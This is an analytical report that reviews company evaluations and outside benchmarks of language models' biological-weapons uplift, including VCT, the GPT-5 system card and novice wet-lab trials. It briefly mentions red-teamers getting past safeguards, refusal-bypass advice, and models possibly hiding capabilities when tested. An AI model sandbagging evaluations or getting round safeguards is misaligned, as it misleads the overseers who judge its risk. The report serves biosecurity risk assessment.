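The published intervals imply standard deviations of roughly 23 and 27 points, so an effect of 0.6 would be a gain of about 14 to 16 points. OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and found no sign that it was, with *p*-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium. These results are evidence against a large effect, because the opposite test, of whether the effect was *less* than 0.6, would have given *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. Failing to show that an effect is large is not usually enough to conclude that it is small. The results are still compatible with a gain of up to about 15 points on the toxin quiz and 11 on the bacterium quiz.

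The more serious problem is that participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards, rather than the helpful-only model. A low score could therefore mean either that the model knew little or that it refused to answer. The test offers some reassurance about the product, as OpenAI said, but the High threshold concerns the model's capability before any safeguards.

One hour is also very short. In OpenAI's threat model, someone would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months to cause harm. Every participant took the quiz without the agent first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

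### GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it gave a different reason for applying its protections. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the High capability, and that OpenAI was applying the protections "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. This is a weaker claim about the model being released than OpenAI made in July, when it argued that a series of small gains might already have carried a model over the threshold.

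The results fit the weaker claim. On OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking scored below ChatGPT agent on ProtocolQA and below o3 on tacit knowledge. SecureBio had made the virology questions harder by requiring the model to pick every correct option instead of one, which lowered the human baseline from 40% to 22.1%. All the models also scored above the new baseline.

For the new test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions per protocol about realistic mistakes. The answers are therefore not online, which avoids the main weakness of ProtocolQA. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for models. This was the closest OpenAI came to publishing a limit, but in its written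 comment on the result, it mentioned only that gpt-5-thinking had beaten o3 by one percentage point, or one or two questions out of 156.

SecureBio tested GPT-5 more systematically than it had tested ChatGPT agent. It ran whole benchmarks ten times each through OpenAI's programming interface (API), rather than typing selected questions by hand. The human experts answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

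| SecureBio benchmark | Human experts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.6% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | Not reported |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | Not reported | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% |

All the models scored well above the human experts, and SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking was about as capable as o3. xAI's Grok 4 scored similarly. The helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 were also close on longer tasks, scoring 0.825 and 0.830 on a virology design task, for example. On a task about automating laboratory work, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, against 0.22 for both o3 and the human baseline. The version with safeguards refused all of these longer tasks.

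In the table, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version on the human pathogen questions, and the gap for o3 was similar, at 12 points. This is odd because helpful-only versions are meant to reveal abilities that refusals hide. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these benchmarks, so removing refusals could do little to raise the scores. The extra training that removes refusals may have made the models somewhat less capable, or the versions may have differed in other ways. Either way, testing only the helpful-only version can underestimate a model's abilities.

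GPT-5 had more outside testers than ChatGPT agent, but most of the findings OpenAI published from them concerned safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both tested the model's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI included none of those results in its system card. In another exercise, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours trying to get past the safeguards. They reported 46 possible ways to do so, and OpenAI judged that three of them had produced specific information of practical use for a weapon. It said its monitoring system would have blocked those answers.

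OpenAI reported no new test with novices for GPT-5. Instead, it cited the July quizzes as evidence that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The quizzes cannot fully support this claim, because OpenAI had designed them to detect only a large effect, and the participants had used ChatGPT agent, not gpt-5-thinking.

These results make it hard to argue that GPT-5 had crossed a biological threshold that o3 had not. In June OpenAI still described o3 as below High, and gpt-5-thinking did no better than o3 in most of the tests. So either o3 was already closer to High than its classification suggested, or OpenAI protected GPT-5 mainly to prepare for its successors, as it said. Preparing early is sensible because GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High and offered through its API. Other companies use the API to build products for users whom OpenAI can't easily identify,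 and OpenAI needs practice with new controls for that setting. But outsiders can learn very little about the model from a classification made for this reason.

### Baselines without limits

Anthropic published limits for most of its tests and said whether each model fell above or below them. OpenAI mostly published human scores, without saying which of them a model would have to beat, or on how many tests, to count as High. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests either. After the July release, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* said it was very unclear how OpenAI translated results into risk, or what results would have worried it.

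Publishing limits exposes a company to criticism. For example, readers can compare Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 with its own rule-out limit. They can't find the same kind of inconsistency at OpenAI, because it committed to too little for its results to contradict. OpenAI was more open in other respects. It published SecureBio's findings in detail, including the failed tests, while Anthropic kept its expert red-teamers' reports private.

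Anthropic's experiments with people used very small groups, while OpenAI's used larger groups but gave them only an hour with a product that had safeguards. In June OpenAI had said it was investing in wet-lab studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks. In July it already had novices, graded quizzes and a helpful-only model. Giving the novices that model would have measured something much closer to OpenAI's own definition of High than any result it published.

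## Benchmarks and technical assessments made outside the companies

Few outsiders could test Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 before release. Models already available were open to anyone, however, and by spring 2025 researchers had published a good deal about how those models performed on biology tasks.

### What was public before each decision

By 22 May 2025, three main sets of test questions were available: WMDP and LAB-Bench, from 2024, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence published in January, concluded that rapid progress on risk benchmarks made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Anthropic wrote something similar about Claude Opus 4 four months later. The report also acknowledged that the real-world effect of AI on weapons development was unclear,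 partly because key evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties is confidential. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published a month before the report, was more sceptical.

Two more assessments came out between the releases of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. On 12 June, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that models from 2024 could already guide people through the work. Ho and Berg's review of the companies' tests followed a day later. In July, before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published SecureBio's findings on ChatGPT agent.

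VCT's developers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI acknowledged the work in a risk management document in February 2025 and said it might add safeguards for virology questions. OpenAI told Chow that it had put new protections against biological misuse on o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had included VCT scores in its recent system cards but proposed no specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment.

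### How VCT works

SecureBio developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to measure whether a model can work out why a virology experiment has failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, they recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average, who wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. (SecureBio gives the number of contributors as 68, while an article from the Center for AI Safety gives 57.) Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

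Other virologists then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and discarded any that they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The answers tend to depend on reading an image correctly, or on things that virologists learn from colleagues and past failures. Some answers may still be online, because the filter removed only the questions that these non-experts could answer.

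For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they said they knew best. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark, and it beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on their own set of questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. All but one of the leading models beat the experts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

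An average of 22.1% looks very low for specialists answering questions on their own subject, but the scoring is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. On a question with *n* statements, the chance of a correct answer is

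*q*ⁿ

With five statements per question, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. Random guessing would score about 3%. So the experts knew much more than their average suggests, and o3 could have doubled their score by being only moderately better on each statement.

SecureBio had another explanation for the gap. The answer key reflects the agreement of several virologists, and individual virologists often disagree with it. A model has learned from the whole field's writing, so it may reproduce the consensus better than any individual can. This would make it a useful adviser, but it would also mean that part of the gap measures agreement with other experts. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it's hard to know which is right.

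VCT covers standard methods that virologists use every day for legitimate work, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous. The test therefore does not measure how dangerous a model is. A sceptic could also object that a novice would never get far enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepted this, but replied that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where things go wrong, which is where VCT begins. This reply seems right for someone who can already run an experiment and describe what happened, but is less convincing for someone who doesn't notice that the experiment has failed.

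### WMDP and LAB-Bench

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They could not ask about the most dangerous material because the questions would be public, so they asked about neighbouring topics. They also wanted the benchmark to test "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model after training. Ho and Berg suspected that this second purpose was why many of the questions read like a science quiz.

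*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to LAB-Bench and lists the compromises in the original. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier, and it included figures directly in the questions, whereas a researcher would have had to find them in a paper.

The table lists these tests alongside VCT. The scores for WMDP and for ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench section on faulty protocols, come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), which the director of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote.

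| | WMDP | ProtocolQA | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledge related to weapons | Errors in laboratory protocols | Failed virology experiments |
| Answer format | One of four options | Multiple choice | All the true statements out of 4 to 10 |
| Human experts | 60% | 79% | 22.1% |
| A leading model, April 2025 | About 87% (o1) | 78% (o3) | 43.8% (o3) |

Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two, because its questions are harder and target practical knowledge relevant to working with animal viruses. They also found that on most public biology benchmarks, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but within about two years the best models had passed the experts and were approaching perfect scores. VCT was the main exception. This saturation weakened much of the evidence the companies relied on, since by Ho and Berg's count benchmarks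 made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Multiple-choice options make any test easier, but they may not change how models compare with people. o3 was close to expert level on ProtocolQA with the options shown and on OpenAI's harder version without them, although the two tests used different experts.

More realistic tasks seem to expose weaknesses that older tests missed. When Laurent and colleagues ran leading models on LABBench2, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. The new tasks require models to write their own answers and often to find the right file or paper first. These results came out in 2026, too late to inform decisions made in 2025, but they suggest that models were less capable at research than their near-perfect scores on LAB-Bench implied.

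### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Anthropic's rule-out tests are based on the assumption that a low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues made the same point about the WMDP benchmark in 2024, noting that a model that knows the relevant facts may still be unable to combine them into the right sequence of steps. Ho and Berg thought this applied to biology benchmarks in general.

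Bayes' rule shows how large this difference can be:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | above threshold) / P(result | below threshold)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models above a biological threshold would beat the experts on VCT, but so would 60% of models below it, because troubleshooting is only part of what an attacker needs. If a model initially has a 20% chance of being above the threshold, a high score raises that to about 28%, while a low score cuts it to about 3%. A low score is likewise stronger evidence than a high one on any test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass and a harmless one might also pass.

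The VCT results of April 2025 removed a reason for thinking that the models were safe, though they did little to show that any model was dangerous. Weaker evidence of safety matters more under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's, because Anthropic's policy treats a model as if it were over the threshold when its status is undecided.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists several ways to underestimate a model. Testers may give it too few tools or poor instructions, and a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. A company might also suppress its model's performance on a test that would trigger costly rules. Scores can also be too high if test answers leak into the training data. SecureBio considers mistakenly clearing a dangerous model far worse than restricting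 a harmless one.

AI Frontiers complained that some companies set their limits so high that a virologist would score below them, even though a virologist has the skills to cause serious harm. The complaint is fair if a company treats any score below such a limit as proof of safety. But a virologist who scores 22% on VCT also has practical laboratory skill and the habit of noticing when something has gone wrong, which no written test measures. A model with the same score has neither, so matching a virologist on VCT does not make it as dangerous as one.

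### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much a high score should worry us depends largely on whether a novice can do the work once the advice is good enough. The argument that most novices can't goes roughly like this:

1. Making a biological weapon requires know-how that nobody can put into words.
2. A language model can pass on only what someone can put into words.
3. A novice with a model will therefore still lack something essential, however well the model scores.

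Brent and McKelvey deny that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and that a model can describe each in words. RAND, the research organisation, published the final version of their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on 31 December 2025, after all three decisions.

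Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned difficult chemistry largely from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory methods people use with animal viruses.

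They also questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a task they regarded as a test case for other viruses. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

The Breivik case shows that one determined amateur learned a demanding technical skill without a teacher. But it is a single case, and the authors chose it because he succeeded. We would need to know how many equally determined people failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells and viruses, which can fail for reasons that are hard to see. Breivik didn't use a language model, so his case isn't evidence of uplift from AI. If ordinary web pages were enough for him, it is evidence that the barrier was already low.

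The poliovirus conversations are direct evidence about AI, but they show only that the authors judged the text to be accurate. Nobody in the study tried to follow it in a lab. The authors also ran the conversations themselves, and a novice might not have known what to ask next or which answers to doubt.

The argument that tacit knowledge is a real barrier also has weaknesses. The term covers both knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down and manual skills that people can learn only by practice. SecureBio argues that models have pieced together much of the first kind from papers, online forums and patents. VCT is good evidence for this, but it provides no evidence about manual skill. Ho and Berg acknowledged that existing tests miss manual skill, but they noted that virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

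The sceptical argument's conclusion doesn't quite follow from its premises either. Even if a model can't put manual skill into words, a novice can learn it by practising, and a good adviser could shorten the practice by explaining each failure. VCT measures this kind of help. A novice would fail to learn the skill only if they had no time or place to practise, and Anthropic's threshold allows the attacker up to a year.

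Access to a laboratory may be a bigger obstacle than expertise. Virology experts cited by Ho and Berg point out that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire "without being noticed". Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to one, and that an attacker might not need one. If access is the main barrier, the concern is mostly about people who already work or study in a laboratory but lack virology expertise. Many of them would fit the companies' description of someone with a basic technical background. The risk would then be narrower than AI Frontiers suggests. It compares a few hundred leading virologists with hundreds of millions of users and infers that public models increase the risk by orders of magnitude. That comparison assumes that everyone with access to a model gains a virologist's abilities.

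Sceptics have identified factors that the benchmarks leave out, and Brent and McKelvey have given reasons to doubt that these missing factors are enough to stop a determined person. Settling this disagreement requires experiments in which novices do the laboratory work, rather than more written questions.

### Where benchmarks rank as evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence on this subject in four levels, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, controlled studies of people working in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses involving AI. It does not rank demonstrations, such as transcripts of a model giving dangerous advice, because they illustrate a claim that needs better support from elsewhere. By this standard, Brent and McKelvey offered a theoretical argument with a demonstration.

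SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but its cost argument for them is strong. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A laboratory study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions, and newer models may be out before it ends. SecureBio proposes running a few large studies to find which benchmark scores correlate with success in the laboratory. Testers could then use those benchmarks to estimate the risk from each new model. No such link had been established in 2025, so companies could measure a model's score precisely without knowing how much the model would help a novice.

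### Later measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023 or early 2024 and gave its first public overview in December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. In late 2024, models first wrote protocols that the institute judged accurate. By the end of 2025, the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. These percentages are maximums, so a typical result could be much lower. They also describe the best systems at each date, without separate scores for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

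SecureBio has moved towards longer tasks because each VCT item is a single question with a single graded answer. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai described ABC-Bench, which tests whether models can write computer scripts or laboratory protocols for biological tasks. Cai said that models that didn't refuse could match the median human expert, and that the researchers had checked some of the protocols in a wet lab, but gave no scores for particular models.

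Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested one of the three models, Claude Opus 4. They ran it ten times on a long virology design task, along with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted every refusal as zero, so the scores may understate what the models can do without safeguards. In the same study, models working alone often did better than novices using models, so a benchmark score can overstate what a novice gets from a model, even on a written task.

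### Whether the evidence pointed to earlier decisions

The public evidence supported both companies' precautions. By May 2025 the hardest available virology test could no longer rule out dangerous capability in the leading models, and nobody had shown that a lack of manual skill or laboratory access would reliably stop a novice.

But earlier models had already beaten the median virologist on VCT. SecureBio found that the first to do so was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and o1 89%. If beating the typical expert had been the trigger, Google should have acted more than a year before Anthropic did.

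Google can't fairly be blamed for missing this in February 2024, because the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) didn't exist yet. It is fairer to judge the companies from early 2025, when they had the results. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February under its weaker protections, and OpenAI released o3 in April without classifying it as High. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, since its red-teaming and planning trial later showed differences between Opus 4 and earlier models that VCT could not detect.

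OpenAI's position is harder to defend. o3 had the highest VCT score yet published, and ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly in searching the literature. The new safeguards on o3 make the delay matter less in practice, but the outside evidence for treating a model as High was about as strong in April as in July.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, even April was too late, because all three models in their study came out in 2024. Meta had let anyone download the weights of one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, and no later classification could add safeguards to copies already downloaded.

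## Experiments with human participants

Both companies' thresholds depend on uplift, which only experiments with people can measure directly. Few researchers outside the companies had run such experiments before May 2025, and the best-known one found no benefit.

### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

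Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two ratings into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan rated 9 for one and 1 for the other scores 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The formula reflects that an attack needs both the biology and the logistics to work.

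Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between biological attack plans written with a model and those written without one. They concluded that models at the time could not usefully help plan such an attack. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information already on the internet.

By May 2025 this result was a poor guide to new models. RAND had used two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The first model that SecureBio found to outscore the median virologist on VCT came out later, in February 2024. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models fell short, so nobody could tell from their result how soon a better model might make a difference.

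Even for the models of 2023, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. It compared four teams without a model to eight similar teams with one. If we treat each team's score as a single observation, the exercise had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was at least nearly two standard deviations. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably affected the scores more than access to a model did.

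The exercise also did not measure uplift for novices. RAND suggested that each of the twelve teams include someone with biology experience. Three extra teams had no such experience, but all three could use a model, so there was no similar team without one to compare them with. The teams received advice on getting past refusals, which suggests that they used ordinary models with safeguards rather than helpful-only versions.

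Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the findings should not be considered conclusive. In September 2025, Anthropic contrasted them with its own planning trial, in which people with access to Claude Opus 4 did write better plans, and pointed to how much models had improved since 2023. That improvement probably explains much of the difference in results, though Anthropic's participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

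### From plans to laboratory work

Planning exercises cannot show whether a novice could carry out the plan. In 2024 Anthropic ran a wet-lab pilot in which eight people worked through basic protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which led it to suspect that tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than many people believed. Anthropic accepted that the pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to settle the question, and it helped sponsor a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

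That trial appears to be the one run by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). The trial began five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4 and ended two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. It therefore tested models from the period when the two companies made their decisions, but neither company had the results at the time.

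### How the Active Site trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half were studying a biological subject, and about a third were studying another scientific or technical subject. Most therefore resembled the people with a basic technical background described in both companies' thresholds.

Active Site randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific databases and YouTube. They could read online forums but not post questions, and Active Site blocked AI tools and messaging. The 77 people in the other group had the same resources plus leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, and the published list of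 models does not include ChatGPT agent. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The materials for the different tasks were not related in any dangerous way.

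Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. Active Site told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main outcome as success at all three core tasks. Four people with models and five with only the internet achieved this, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The head counts for the individual tasks can be calculated from the percentages, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

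| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
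| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. On average, people with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. This difference is statistically significant but not very strong evidence by itself, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

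The trial was not wholly independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of it and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped with the design and operations. But Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind assessment would also have made it hard to steer the result.

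### What the trial could have missed

The main result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better.

Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. So if models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would more likely than not have missed it.

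Active Site's pilot work had suggested success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the lower success rate seen in the trial, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 350 people per group, on a standard calculation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast in a survey of experts and superforecasters was also too high, at 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large.

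Anthropic derived its limits, ratios of 2.8 and 5, for a "real-world" uplift trial, and Active Site's is the closest published experiment to one. The interval for Active Site's ratio of success rates had an upper end of 2.62. On its face, this puts the models of mid-2025 just below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable.

I would not conclude much from such a narrow margin, and the comparison is also inexact. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain the materials, which is part of Anthropic's threshold. It also tested access to a set of models rather than Opus 4, and Claude models accounted for only about a quarter of participants' use.

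### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned, a hierarchical Bayesian regression that combined all five tasks. They assumed that access to models has related effects on different tasks, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on data from tasks with many. The regression also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

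For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate is 1.42 times as high with models as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. (The interval for the main outcome, which covers all three core tasks together, also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation.) The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though it is quite possible that there is none.

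The estimate of 1.42 applies to a single task, and making a weapon would take many. In the same analysis, the estimated ratio for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the single-task ratio applied to each of three independent tasks, the success rate for all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as high. At the top of the single-task interval, it would be 18 times as high.

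The gains didn't multiply partly because the tasks weren't independent. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding with the cells. Even allowing for this, if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about two people in each group would have completed all three tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so success was concentrated in a few people who were good at several things. Some of them worked without a model, which suggests that the most capable novices may not have needed one.

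Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got before they stopped. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through to the later counts. When they analysed each person's furthest step instead, the probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably helped novices to start and to get further, though few finished.

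### Large gains on paper

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in their study of novices working on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did long computational tasks. Most did one task each, either with models or without.

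The headline result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. Some of the individual results were striking:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
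| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

These results show that people who know little biology can get expert-level answers from a model. They don't quite show that the novices outperformed experts under equal conditions, because the novices had up to an hour and a half for each VCT question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The written results also depend on only ten people, some of whom may have had practice testing language models. Only 11% of all participants used Opus 4, which Anthropic released halfway through the study.

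The long virology task is the exception. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper it was based on, and those with a model had no advantage. The researchers suggested that participants now had to understand a paper rather than find it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly in searching the literature.

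### Why the gains shrank at the bench

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from their baselines. Novices without models scored 5.1% on VCT, barely above random guessing, which left room for a large ratio. In the lab, 55% of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even a 100% success rate with a model would have been only 1.8 times as high. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, but the odds ratio for growing cells was also about 1.8, still well below 4.16, so the baselines don't explain the whole difference.

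Someone taking a written test can copy a correct answer from the model, but someone at the bench still has to carry out the advice. The test also supplies a clear description of the problem, usually in an expert's vocabulary, while a novice in a lab has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues thought this could explain much of the gap. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

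The length of the study also favoured the internet group. Over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts, many participants could find the information themselves, whereas a novice in a test lasting an hour or two may never find the right page. If so, we would expect models to help people work faster more often than they helped people succeed where they would otherwise have failed, and the cell results fit this pattern.

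To assemble DNA, participants had to choose specific fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested incorrect ones. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the correct materials. Opus 4 had reached human level on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, which cover much the same kind of work, so a high benchmark score may not mean that a model gives people correct advice on such tasks.

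The students may also have used the models badly. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so the novices were not using all of the models' ability. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped, although more skilful use might have.

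### Whether the results carry over to a real attempt

The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they could work openly. Active Site supplied the starting materials for each task, so participants didn't have to use what they had made in one stage for the next. Active Site also simplified some of the work, particularly DNA assembly, and the virus was harmless to the people handling it. The success rates of about 5% and 7% therefore almost certainly overstate the share of novices who could complete a real project in the same time.

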